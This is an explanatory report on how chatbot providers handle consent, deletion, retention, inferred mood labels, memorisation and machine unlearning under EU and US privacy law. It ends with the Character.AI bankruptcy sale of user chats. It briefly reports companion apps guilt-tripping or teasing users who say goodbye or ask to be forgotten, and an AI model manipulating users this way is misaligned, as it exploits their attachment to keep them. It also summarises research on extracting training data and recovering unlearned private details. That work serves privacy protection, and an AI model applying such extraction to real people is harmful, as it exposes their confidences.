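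A provider could run the filter only when it assembles training data, on copies without account details, and discard the scores immediately. The company already processes every message to answer it, so a temporary score adds little to what it knows. Storing a history of someone's moods in her advertising profile would add more. The objection that detection defeats its own purpose is therefore strong against lasting labels but fairly weak against temporary ones.

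Even if the scores are temporary, sorting chats by signs of depression probably counts as processing health data, as Mira's suicide check does, so the provider would need explicit consent to the filter unless another exception applied. It could ask, "May we check your chats so that we can leave emotional ones out of training?" If she refused, the safe course would be not to train on any of her chats.

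### Separate spaces, filters on the device and choices per chat

A provider can reserve part of its app for personal matters and apply stricter rules to everything there. Users then sort their own conversations, and the provider doesn't have to judge each message. The weakness of this approach is that many sensitive conversations happen outside the reserved space. In 2026, among people with access to OpenAI's separate health space, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside it, because the questions came up while they were talking about something else. Emotional conversations probably stray even more, since a request for something as ordinary as a recipe for one may lead a user to explain why she is eating alone.

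OpenAI originally designed ChatGPT to suggest moving health conversations into the protected space. This helps people who forget to use it, but it reintroduces detection, because the software has to recognise the subject first. After finding how many health conversations happened outside that space, OpenAI instead let ChatGPT use health information across conversations.

Filtering on the user's device keeps the analysis away from the provider. A small program on her phone could mark each message "do not train" or "do not use for ads" before sending it, and she could correct its mistakes. Unless the chatbot itself ran on the phone, the provider would still receive the text, so the mark would protect her only against later uses, and only if the provider respected it.

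If the phone marks only emotional messages, the marks also show the provider which messages are emotional. The program could hide the emotional messages by marking some ordinary ones at random. In the example above, an accurate filter that also marked one in five ordinary chats would mark about 223,000 chats per million, of which only 13% would be emotional. The company would lose about a fifth of its ordinary training data, which it is unlikely to accept unless the law or its customers require it.

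Letting users choose for each conversation does not require detecting emotional data, and some products already offer this choice. ChatGPT's temporary chats create no memories, and OpenAI does not train on them or show ads in them. Users can also stop these chats from drawing on existing memories, but according to OpenAI's *Temporary Chat FAQ*, they cannot change this setting once the conversation has started. They therefore have to predict whether a conversation will become personal. If they save the chat, it becomes an ordinary one under their usual settings.

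Other options for single chats protect users less than they appear to. OpenAI introduced locked chats on 20 October 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. They hide a conversation behind a PIN or the phone's lock, which is useful if a partner might pick up the phone, but they don't change the training setting. OpenAI could add a "never train on this chat" option to the same menu. Users could then decide after the conversation, when they know what they have said, as long as OpenAI waits before copying it into a training set.

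A provider could also keep training and advertising off until the user chooses which conversations to share for those purposes. She could share only her conversations about recipes, without giving a reason. The company would receive much less data, and the people who shared it would probably differ from its other users. This would be the simplest design for a provider that wanted specific consent without analysing anyone's feelings.

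## Withdrawing consent and deleting stored conversations

Someone who shared a conversation for training may later want the company to stop using it or to delete it. Withdrawing consent only stops the use. Erasure, which removes the text, has its own rules in the GDPR and usually its own button in the app.

### Taking consent back

Article 7(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to withdraw consent and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. The EDPB's consent guidelines give the example of a music festival that collects consent to marketing with one click during an online ticket sale and makes customers phone a call centre to withdraw it. The call is free, but the centre is open only in business hours, and the EDPB considers this a breach. By the same standard, if the invented companion app Mira asks for consent on a screen inside the app, it can't make people withdraw by email.

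If a woman withdraws her consent to training on 1 December, the training Mira did on her chats in November with her consent stays lawful, but Mira can't use those chats in a new training run on 2 December. Nor can it quietly carry on under legitimate interests, because the EDPB's guidelines rule out switching legal grounds in that way.

Rules on withdrawing consent help only people who gave it. *Right to Withdraw Consent for Processing*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, counts withdrawal clauses on 295 of 352 platforms. Character.AI's clause covers people who "had previously provided consent" under applicable law. In Europe, OpenAI relies on legitimate interests rather than consent for training, so its users there have no consent to withdraw. They can object under Article 21, but OpenAI could continue if it showed compelling grounds that override their interests.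 A company that relies on consent alone could not use those grounds to continue after a user withdrew.

A user's rights can differ even within one app. Google relies on consent for using voice recordings to improve its services, but on legitimate interests for using chats to improve its models. If the woman in Dublin tells Gemini about her break-up aloud, she can withdraw consent to Google using the recording to improve its services, but if she types the same words, she can only object to Google using them to improve its models.

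The off switches also differ in how they affect past chats. When a Claude user turns off model training, Anthropic excludes her old and new chats from future training, but not from training already under way. Turning off Gemini's Keep Activity setting does not affect chats that reviewers have already read. In ChatGPT, turning off Memory leaves old chats in place, and if the user turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from them. Turning off the narrower "Reference chat history" setting has a stronger effect, because OpenAI then schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days.

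### When a company must erase

Article 17 of the GDPR, headed *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, does not oblige a company to erase data just because someone asks. One of six grounds must apply:

- the company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected it for;
- the person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal ground;
- she objects, and the company has no overriding reason to continue (for direct marketing, an objection is always enough);
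- the company handled the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law requires erasure;
- the company collected the data from a child through an online service.

The ground for erasing data collected from children still applies after the person has grown up, so it would help a 16-year-old whose mother consented when she was 12 and who wants those conversations deleted.

Withdrawing consent does not always entitle a user to erasure. According to Recording Law's *GDPR Right to Be Forgotten* (2026), a company can refuse if it can name another legal ground, such as a contract or legitimate interests. This is true of ordinary data, but neither ground is among the Article 9 exceptions that allow a company to process health data. If a user withdraws her explicit consent for Mira to hold a message about antidepressants, Mira will normally have to erase it. If she wrote only "I miss him", Mira might argue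 that it needs the message to provide the service until she deletes it or leaves. So whether sadness counts as health data also affects how easily she can have a message like this erased.

Article 17(3) of the GDPR exempts data from erasure only as far as the company needs it for freedom of expression, duties under EU or national law, public health, archiving and research, or legal claims. The exception for legal claims is the most likely to matter for a chatbot. If a family sues a provider over a suicide, for example, both sides may need the conversations.

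A company must respond to a request within one month, according to Bird & Bird's *Right to erasure and right to restriction of processing*, though the GDPR allows up to two further months in difficult cases. Under Article 19, the company must also tell everyone it gave the data to about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The GDPR doesn't mention backups. The UK regulator, the ICO, accepts that a copy may stay in a backup until the company overwrites it, provided the company uses it for nothing else.

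### Washington and California

Washington's My Health My Data Act gives stronger deletion rights over a narrower range of data. Consumers can withdraw consent to the collection and sharing of their health data and have the data deleted without giving a reason. The act's section *Consumer rights and requests* (Washington State Legislature) requires a company to delete the data from every part of its network. The company must also notify everyone it shared the data with, including contractors, and they must delete their copies too. The company has 45 days to comply, which it can extend once by another 45, and up to six months to delete data from backups. If it refuses, the consumer can appeal within the company and then complain to the attorney general.

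The Act has few exceptions. SixFifty, a legal software company, points out that there is none for records that other laws require a company to keep, which could force the company to break one law or the other. The Act does let companies use data against fraud, harassment, security incidents and illegal activity, but they must prove that the exemption applies. It would probably cover a record of threats against an ex-husband but not a self-harm score, because self-harm doesn't fall into any of those categories. A user in Seattle could therefore arguably demand that the score be deleted.

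California's right to delete, part of the California Consumer Privacy Act, covers more than health data but applies only to companies above certain thresholds. It covers information a business collected "from the consumer" (text reproduced in Greenberg Traurig, *Sec. 5. Consumers’ Right to Delete Personal Information*), so it may not cover what the company inferred. Margau reports in *Handling Deletion Requests Under the CCPA* that from 1 January 2027 the right will also cover data bought from third parties, but that would not clearly include a label the company created itself.

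The statute also has eight exceptions. Some are broad, such as those for debugging, security, and internal uses the consumer would expect. A company that keeps data under an exception must explain its refusal to delete and may use the data only for the purpose that exception allows.

Regulations from the state's privacy agency, the CPPA (2026), let a business de-identify data or combine it into totals instead of erasing it. This works for purchase records but is a poor substitute for erasing a conversation about a marriage, because someone who knew the couple could recognise them from the story even with every name removed. The regulations also let a business leave data in a backup until it restores the backup or next uses it for a sale, disclosure or commercial purpose, which may never happen. More usefully, they allow a business to offer deletion of selected data if it also offers a single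 option to delete everything, so a provider could let users remove conversations about one subject.

| | GDPR | Washington | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data covered** | All personal data, if one of the six grounds applies | Consumer health data, including inferences | Personal information collected from the consumer |
| **Time to comply** | One month, or up to three | 45 days, or up to 90 | 45 days, or up to 90 |
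| **Backups** | No specific rule | Six months at most | No fixed limit |
| **Other holders** | Company must inform them | Company must inform them, and they must delete | Contractors must delete; company must inform buyers, with exceptions |
| **Legal duty to keep data** | Exception for EU and national law | No general exception | Exception |

### What a delete button reaches

Most people will press delete without invoking any of these laws. What happens then depends on where the company has put the copies.

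When a user deletes a ChatGPT chat, it disappears from the visible history immediately and the user can't recover it. Archiving also removes a chat from the main list, but the chat stays in the account until the user deletes it. Under OpenAI's retention rules, files can remain after the chat is deleted. For example, a user who uploaded a former partner's last letter would also have to delete it from the file library if ChatGPT saved it there.

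OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* describes a similar limit for connected apps. If a user has let ChatGPT read her email, disconnecting the account stops further access, but information from her email stays in earlier chats until she deletes those chats.

Saved memories have to be deleted separately from conversations. OpenAI tells users that removing a remembered fact completely requires deleting the saved memory, the chat where they first mentioned it, and any other source where it appears. OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Google keeps some usage records, such as how often someone uses Gemini, for as long as the account exists. These records contain none of the user's words, but a record of nightly use could still be revealing.

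Human review and safety checks create the longest-lasting copies of conversations, and user feedback can too. When a user who has turned off Keep Activity rates a Gemini reply, Google still collects up to 24 hours of their chats along with the rating, and may keep them for up to three years, disconnected from their account.

The table gives the periods that the three companies state on their retention pages.

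| After a user deletes a chat | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary copy** | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Usually about two months |
| **Backups** | No separate period for personal chats | No separate period | Up to six months |
| **Flagged or reviewed chats** | Longer if security or law requires; no limit given | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 | Up to 3 years |
| **Chats sent with feedback** | No period given | 5 years | Up to 3 years |
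| **Copies without identity** | No limit given | Up to 5 years for training; possibly longer for research | May remain in anonymous form |

Companion apps can be vaguer, as Replika's missing storage period showed.

Deleting a conversation rarely removes other people's copies of it. Google warns that deleting something from an account does not remove copies held by people who received it. If the woman sent a friend a screenshot of her chat, no provider can delete it.

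Deleting an account may not remove a character the user has published. Suppose a user built a Character.AI character that talked like her former partner, gave it some of their history, and made it public. Character.AI reserves the right to keep such a character active even if its creator deletes her data and account, according to a privacy policy dated May 2026 and quoted in ConductAtlas' *Popular Characters Retention After Account Deletion*. ConductAtlas classes the clause as unique among the platforms it tracks.

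The clause makes some sense, since other users may also have become attached to the character. But under Article 17, Character.AI would need a specific justification for keeping any personal data in the character, and other users' affection is not an obvious one. The former partner could also ask Character.AI to erase details about himself, although he never used the app and may not know the character exists.

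### One deletion, dated

Suppose the woman in Dublin wrote about her break-up to both ChatGPT and Gemini in September 2026. ChatGPT saved the memory "recently separated, sleeping badly". On 20 October, a Google reviewer read one of her Gemini chats. On 1 December, she deletes the chats in both apps and assumes her data is gone.

| Date | What happens | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | The chats disappear from both apps | OpenAI confirms this; Google says it aims for it |
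| 31 December 2026 | OpenAI's deadline for deleting the ChatGPT chats | Confirmed, except for de-identified copies and security or legal reasons |
| 15 January 2027 | ChatGPT suggests a dinner for one; she finds the saved memory and deletes it | OpenAI warns that a memory can outlast its chat |
| About 1 February 2027 | Google finishes deleting the Gemini chats from its main systems | Google's usual time, which it says can be longer |
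| 14 February 2027 | OpenAI's log of the deleted memory expires | Confirmed as a maximum |
| About 1 June 2027 | Google's last backup copy expires | Six months confirmed; unclear whether they run from her request |
| 20 October 2029 | Google's copy of the reviewed chat expires | Three years confirmed; the date assumes they run from the review |
| Unknown | Any OpenAI safety summary, de-identified copy or copy under a legal order expires | No dates given |

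The backup and recovery periods come from Google's general retention policy. The main deletion often includes a month when Google can restore data removed by accident.

Much of this delay has an ordinary technical reason, and a backup that nobody opens does little harm. Chats selected for human review are more worrying because people work with them. They are also the hardest for users to have deleted, since Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can show it is unable to identify a user in its data does not have to act on her erasure request unless she supplies information that identifies her. She could describe the chat, but she would first have to know that it had been selected for review.

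OpenAI's safety summaries are short notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI's announcement does not give a storage period for them or describe a way to delete them. If she had written in September that she saw no point in going on, she could not tell from the announcement whether a note about it still existed in December. She could ask for a copy of her data under Article 15, and it would be sensible to do so before deleting anything.

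If she had used Claude, an ordinary chat would also be gone by 31 December. If Anthropic's automated systems had flagged the chat as breaking the usage rules, its text could remain until September 2028 and the systems' scores for it until September 2033, five years longer, assuming that both periods run from the date of the chat.

### When a court overrides deletion

Courts can suspend this timetable. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had asked it to erase. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business customers who used its models through their own software. It exempted the Enterprise and Edu plans, and customers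 whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

OpenAI appealed, and its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. That October, the company wrote that it still held limited data from April to September 2025 because the newspaper continued to demand it. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

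If one person in Dublin and another in Boston had each deleted a ChatGPT conversation on 1 June 2025, OpenAI would ordinarily have erased both by 1 July. Under the order, it would have kept both through the summer. After 26 September, OpenAI was free to delete the Dublin conversation but may still have held the Boston one. The update gives no date for deleting either.

For the person in Dublin, the order was hard to reconcile with the GDPR. Article 17 lets a company keep data to meet a legal duty, but only a duty under EU law or the law of an EU member state, and Article 48 restricts the recognition of foreign court orders that are not based on an international agreement. As the defendant, OpenAI could have pointed to the exception for legal claims, but it is doubtful that defending a copyright case required keeping everybody's deleted chats, most of which had nothing to do with newspapers.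 On whether the order broke the GDPR, OpenAI said only that it had to follow the law and that the newspaper's demand did not match OpenAI's privacy standards.

In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld a separate order to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, according to Gross (2026) in *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*. Gross, who used to audit online platforms, concludes from the two orders that OpenAI can keep chats that people thought they could delete.

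That claim is too sweeping. By her own account, the 20 million conversations were sampled from years of ordinary logs, so a chat deleted before OpenAI drew the sample was probably not in it. The preservation order did make deletion ineffective for several months, but the production order is better read as a reason to delete early.

Customers whose chats OpenAI never stored were the safest, because there was nothing to preserve. A companion app could also promise not to store chats, but then it couldn't use anything from earlier conversations.

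### Losing the companion

A companion chatbot can draw only on what the provider has stored about its user. If she has a year of conversations and memories erased, the chatbot may keep the same name and voice but no longer have details such as her job. For someone who valued the relationship, this could feel like the end of it. Some Replika users grieved when the company removed some of their companions' behaviors, but they had not chosen that change. A person who deletes a companion on purpose may feel relieved.

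Legally, this loss is probably not a penalty for withdrawing consent, because the provider is only forgetting what she asked it to forget. But it still makes her right harder to use. She may leave a year of intimate messages with a company she no longer trusts because deleting them would mean losing the companion, even if the company does nothing to discourage her.

Providers can reduce that loss by separating the choices. A user who objects only to training should be able to stop it, for old chats as well as new, with no effect on the companion. A user who doesn't want full transcripts on a server could delete those and keep a short list of facts. ChatGPT's separate storage of memories, which surprised the woman in the timeline, would suit this user. When a user deletes a chat, the app could ask whether to delete the memories made from it too.

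A pause option would help people who are unsure whether to delete what Mira remembers. If Mira relies on consent to remember health information and the user withdraws it, Article 17 normally requires Mira to erase those memories, so a user who only wanted a month's break would lose them. Mira could instead offer to keep the memories locked and unused, and ask for consent to storage alone. Many people would probably prefer this to erasure if they were deciding after a bad night.

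Whether deletion should be reversible is harder to decide. OpenAI can't restore a deleted chat, while Google makes some allowance for accidental deletion. Someone who erases her companion late at night might want it back the next morning, but someone who fears that a controlling partner will read her chats needs them to become unrecoverable immediately. The app could offer both "delete now" and "delete in 30 days", and explain the difference in one line.

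She can also take a copy with her. Article 20 of the GDPR gives people a machine-readable copy of data they provided when the company relies on consent or a contract to process it. Gemini accepts chats imported from other AI services, so a user could move her history to a new chatbot. The new chatbot might have the details of her break-up but sound nothing like the old one, and a second company would then have a copy of her conversations.

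An app can also make withdrawal harder by how it responds to the request. In De Freitas's tests, several companion apps responded to a goodbye by guilt-tripping or teasing the user, and a request to be forgotten gives them a better opportunity to do this. If a user consented with one tap but has to listen to her companion beg before she can withdraw, withdrawing is no longer as easy as consenting. Mira should handle the request on the same plain screen where it asked for consent.

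## Erasing inferences and what a model has learned

Even if Mira erases every message the woman in Dublin sent, two traces may remain. Mira's software may have labelled her "probably depressed", given her a self-harm score or put her in an advertising category such as "newly single". Mira may also have trained a model on her chats, which would have slightly changed the model's internal numbers. Deleting her messages doesn't necessarily remove either trace, because neither is a copy of her words. Some participants in a survey by Kwesi and colleagues reasonably doubted that deletion controls removed such inferences.

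### Inferences as personal data

Under the GDPR, almost anything a company records about someone it can identify is personal data, and Fabiano considers emotional data to be included. In Nowak (2017), an Irish trainee accountant asked to see his marked exam script, and the Court of Justice held that the examiner's comments were his personal data because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. A label such as "probably depressed" on the woman's account is also an assessment.

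In its 2014 ruling on Dutch immigration files, the Court held that an official's legal analysis of an application was not personal data, although the facts in it were. A provider might cite this ruling to argue that mood labels are not personal data either, but a mood label describes a person rather than applying the law to a case.

The woman can therefore ask Mira for the label under Article 15 and have it corrected under Article 16. She can also have it erased if one of the grounds in Article 17 applies.

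The right to correction is awkward to apply to inferred moods. A depression score of 0.8 accurately records what the software calculated, even if the user is well, so Mira could claim there is nothing to correct. But the GDPR judges accuracy against the purpose of the data. If Mira uses the score to decide how its companion talks to her, a score that wrongly treats her as ill is inaccurate for that purpose. Article 16 also lets people add a statement to incomplete data. Erasure is usually simpler because nobody has to establish how she felt in September.

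California gives people a clear right to see inferences. The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) concluded that consumers can demand inferences a business generated itself if the business drew them from the kinds of information listed in the state's privacy act and uses them to build a profile of the consumer. The listed kinds cover most of what a chatbot collects, and the Act expressly mentions profiles that reflect "psychological trends". Mira's mood label would meet both conditions, but a postcode that a shop looked up to deliver one parcel and then deleted would fail the second because the shop did not use it to build a profile.

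Businesses don't have to disclose trade secrets. The California Attorney General distinguished the algorithm, which may be a trade secret, from its result for one person, and put the burden of proving trade secrecy on the business.

California's right to know covers everything a business has collected "about" a consumer, so it is wider than the state's right to delete, which may not cover inferences. Since 2023, Californians who can't require a business to delete a wrong mood label have been able to ask the business to correct it. This might still lead to deletion, because state regulations let a business delete disputed information instead of correcting it if deletion doesn't harm the consumer or the consumer agrees.

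### How a user could find out

These rights are of little use to people who don't know that the records exist. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 80 regular ChatGPT users who had obtained their data through the GDPR's right of access and donated it to research. The files of 65 users contained a total of 2,050 memory entries. For 96% of the entries, the researchers found no request from the user to remember anything.

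They then used a language model to sort the entries. It classed 52% as containing psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. It also found health information in the memories of 35% of users, although OpenAI's policy was not to store such details unless users asked. The sorting was rough. The model's labels for the legal categories matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time, and it classed just 28% of entries as personal data, when in law every entry on a user's account is personal data.

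Many users could find such entries on ChatGPT's memory page without a formal request. Risk scores and advertising categories are harder to find, so a user should ask for them by name. She could write, "Please send me every label, score, summary or category you have created about me, with its source, its recipients and how long you will keep it." Article 15 entitles her to all of this. The right to take data to another service covers only data she provided, so it does not cover these inferences.

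### Memorisation

Training a model leaves a different kind of trace. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. The training program compares each prediction with the real word, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more likely. Over billions of passages, the model mostly learns general patterns, for example that people who write about break-ups often write about sleep. Sometimes it also learns a passage so closely that, given the opening words, it can produce the rest, which researchers call memorisation.

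According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), memorisation tends to increase when a passage is rare, when it appears repeatedly, when the model is larger and when the prompt includes more of the original context. Much of the woman's story resembles thousands of other break-ups, but her former partner's full name and the street he moved to are distinctive and could identify them both.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained their own models so that they could control the training data, and inserted biographies, chats and other texts into it up to 256 times each. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the whole collection, so a password that appeared once was less likely to be memorised in a larger collection. The models could also forget text that appeared only early in training.

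By that measure, one chat among trillions of words is fairly safe. But a companion app may fine-tune a ready-made model on its own users' chats, so the collection is small and the chats come last in training. According to *TRAP* (2026), models memorise more at this stage when the collection is smaller, when each step makes larger adjustments, and when training goes on too long. Stopping earlier prevents much of the leakage but not all of it.

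The most relevant measurements come from *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026). The researchers fine-tuned chatbots that handle practical tasks, then tried to recover the training data. When they had no prior knowledge of the conversations, up to 67% of the single values they extracted, such as phone numbers, were genuine, as were up to 26% of the complete records of what a user had asked for. When they supplied part of a record, these figures rose to 100% for single values and over 70% for complete records. These best-case results measure how many guesses were right, not what share of users could be exposed.

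Training a model to produce only the chatbot's side of a conversation may not prevent it from memorising users' personal information. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that models memorised personal information even when it appeared only in the inputs, which is where a user's messages would be.

Ordinary users are unlikely to come across training data that a model has memorized. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), chat models tend not to repeat training data under standard extraction methods, but further fine-tuning can bring it out. Researchers obtained pieces of New York Times articles from ChatGPT this way. In *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with email addresses and small open models. Later fine-tuning raised the share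 they could recover from 42% to 63% in a model that had previously learned the addresses, but produced no gain in a matched model that had never seen them. A provider therefore can't assume that a test result will still hold after the model's next update.

Most of these tests look for exact strings, which are easy to check. They could miss a break-up retold in different words, even though friends of the couple might recognise it. Wei and colleagues mention early experiments in which even small models trained on chat histories indirectly leaked the speakers' personas.

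### When a model is anonymous

If a model still contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the model itself. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models store no personal data, so people's rights would cover a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not the model. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December at the Irish regulator's request, rejected this as a general rule.

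The EDPB considers that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the model wasn't designed to reveal it. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, both the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from the model and the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, deliberately or not, are insignificant. Regulators must consider every method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. A model that anyone can download must therefore meet a harder test than one that only a company's staff can access.

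Some models cannot be considered anonymous because they are designed to reveal or imitate personal data they were trained on. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to imitate their voice. The same would presumably apply to a companion fine-tuned to write like a user's former partner.

The company has to prove its claim that the model is anonymous. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks, and a regulator that finds the documentation unconvincing can treat this as a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance. The fine-tuning results make anonymity especially hard to prove for a provider that publishes its model.

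If a model is not anonymous, a user's right to erasure should in principle extend to it, but the EDPB doesn't explain what erasing one person from a model would involve. As extra safeguards, it suggests that companies could wait between collecting conversations and training on them, to give people time to object. It also suggests that they could let people report when a chatbot has repeated their data, then try to remove it.

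### When the training was unlawful

The opinion also covers models that a company trained without a valid legal ground. A regulator can fine the company or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully. If the company can't separate that data from the rest, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. In deciding this, the regulator considers whether the company could retrain the model instead.

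Whether anyone may keep using the model depends on who runs it and what remains in it:

- If the model still contains personal data and the same company runs it, regulators decide case by case. The unlawful training counts against the company if it relies on legitimate interests.
- If another company runs such a model, regulators ask whether it checked how the developer had obtained the data.
- If the developer made the model truly anonymous first, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use.

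Under the last rule, a company could train a model unlawfully on people's confidences, make the model anonymous and keep most of the commercial benefit. Regulators could still fine the company for the training, so the deterrent depends on the size of the fine.

In the United States, the FTC has required several companies to delete models. Everalbum, a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and kept the pictures of people who had deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. A 2021 settlement required it to delete the pictures, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with them. The FTC reached a similar settlement in 2022 with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data in its Kurbo app. In 2023 it required Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, to delete models derived from customers' videos that it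 had reviewed unlawfully.

All three orders came from settlements, so no judge had to decide whether the remedy was lawful when a company objected to it. They also concerned fairly specialised products. Deleting a general assistant because of some of its users' chats would be much more drastic, and a court might well find it disproportionate. An individual user also cannot demand such an order from the FTC.

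### Removing one conversation from a model

A provider that wants to honour a single user's request has several options, which differ greatly in cost and in what they achieve.

The cheapest method filters the model's outputs and leaves the model itself unchanged. A separate program checks each reply and blocks any that contain, say, the woman's phone number. The provider must therefore keep the number, or a coded version of it, for the filter to check against. This works reasonably well for phone numbers but badly for stories, because the model can retell them in other words. Anyone with direct access to the model can bypass the filter.

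**Retraining.** The provider removes her chats from the training data and trains a new model from scratch. Researchers measure other methods against retraining because the new model was not trained on her chats. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies in AI, retraining is impractical for large language models because it may take months.

In **sharded training**, the provider prepares for deletions by dividing the data into parts, called shards, and training a separate smaller model on each. It then combines the models' predictions, for example by averaging them.

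Suppose Mira divides a million chats into 20 shards of 50,000 and trains a separate model on each. The woman's chat is in shard 7. When she asks Mira to remove it, Mira deletes it, retrains the shard 7 model on the remaining 49,999 chats and leaves the other 19 models alone. Shard 7 holds about a twentieth of the data, so if training on everything takes 20 days, the retraining takes about one.

The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If Mira collects 20 requests and each falls in a random shard, they will affect about 13 of the 20 shards on average, so Mira must retrain on nearly two-thirds of the data. With 100 requests, it will almost always have to retrain on nearly all of it. Mira should keep each user's chats in one shard, or a single person's request could affect all 20.

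Developers seldom train large language models this way. Each small model is trained on only a twentieth of the text, and language models generally improve with more data. The provider also has to run 20 models to produce one answer, and a passage that several users pasted into their chats may be in several shards. The method suits fine-tuning better. Mira could start from a base model that was not trained on its users' chats and train only a small add-on for each shard.

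**Approximate unlearning.** The provider adjusts the finished model to weaken the influence of particular data. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the general form. If *D* is all the training data and *F* is the part to forget, the ideal result is the model that training on *D* without *F* would have produced. Practical methods try to approach it by making this sum as small as possible:

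*forget loss* (on *F*) + λ × *retain loss* (on the rest of *D*)

The forget loss is low when the model no longer produces the targeted text, and the retain loss is low when it still handles everything else well. λ sets the weight of the retain loss. A common way to make a model forget the targeted text is to reverse ordinary training, so that each adjustment makes the real next word in that text less likely.

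This takes little computation because the provider changes the model using a small number of examples. But if Mira has already deleted the chat, or removed its link to the woman's account, it may not have the examples it needs. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) also cites a warning that unlearning one person's data can weaken other people's privacy.

### Whether unlearning removes information

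A model may still contain information that it no longer gives in its answers. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2025). After unlearning, they fine-tuned models on some of the supposedly removed facts and tested them on the others. For facts learned in their original training, the models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

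Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran a test closer to an erasure request. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained two open models until the models reproduced every detail. They then tried to remove selected details with five unlearning methods.

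When asked directly, a model often gave nonsense, as though the information had gone. But several methods work by making the true answer less likely, so it was often the answer the model rated least likely. By checking the lowest-rated answers, the researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcode information that one method was meant to remove. Another method had mostly taught the model to say it didn't know. It appeared to have removed 82% of the information on years of birth, but that figure fell to 3% when the researchers made the model choose among possible years.

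They also trained a model that had never seen the selected details, and the same techniques did no better than chance on it. That comparison is the best evidence that the unlearned models still contained the information.

The 97% figure comes from the postcodes of only five invented people, and the researchers had full access to the model, which chatbot users don't have. Information was much harder to recover after one method, negative preference optimisation, although a wider search still found traces. Li and colleagues also found that recovery fell sharply after this method. Unlearning can therefore make private information considerably harder to extract. But in Hu and colleagues' tests, settings that resisted recovery often damaged the model's other abilities, and no current test shows that a method has removed everything.

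### What a provider can truthfully promise

The table takes promises that a provider might make about a conversation it has already used in training.

| Promise | Can the provider truthfully make it? |
|---|---|
| "We won't use this chat in future training" | Yes, if it can still find every copy in its training data |
| "The chatbot won't repeat your phone number" | It can promise to filter the number, but not that the filter will always work |
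| "We have unlearned your chat" | Only as "we have made it harder to extract", with the tests it ran |
| "Your chat no longer affects our model" | Only after retraining without it, either fully or by shard |
| "Our model contains no personal data" | Only with evidence that would satisfy a regulator |
| "We will retire this model by a certain date" | Yes, and this may be the most useful promise |

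Retiring a model removes the influence of her chat only if the next model doesn't inherit it. If the provider builds the replacement by continuing to train the old model, or trains it on text the old model wrote, some influence may carry over. A provider should therefore say what the replacement starts from. Mira could tell the woman:

> We used chats from March to June to train our current model. We have deleted yours and the labels we made from them, but we can't remove their effect from that model. We will stop using it by 30 June 2027. Its replacement will start from a base model that was never trained on our users' chats, and we won't train the replacement on yours.

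## When the company holding the conversations is sold

Mira's promise to retire its model by June 2027 depends on Mira still controlling the model. Companion app companies go bankrupt or change owners, and their users' conversations may be among the few assets a buyer wants. The woman in Dublin agreed to let one company keep her messages about her break-up, but a sale could pass them to another company she has never heard of.

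A US court is now considering such a sale. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it sells assets or deals with its debts. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced a sale of "all or substantially all" of its assets, free of other people's claims on them. As of 5 December, Judge Brendan Shannon had not ruled on the sale and was due to consider it at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

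### What was for sale

Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, excluding user data. The app, the brand, the AI models and the users' records went to auction on 1 December.

Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) describes the records on behalf of 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia. They cover more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belong to registered minors:

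- chat histories, including sexual conversations and conversations with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts;
- the user's profile;
- IP addresses, which show roughly where a device was, and possibly other location data;
- risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged.

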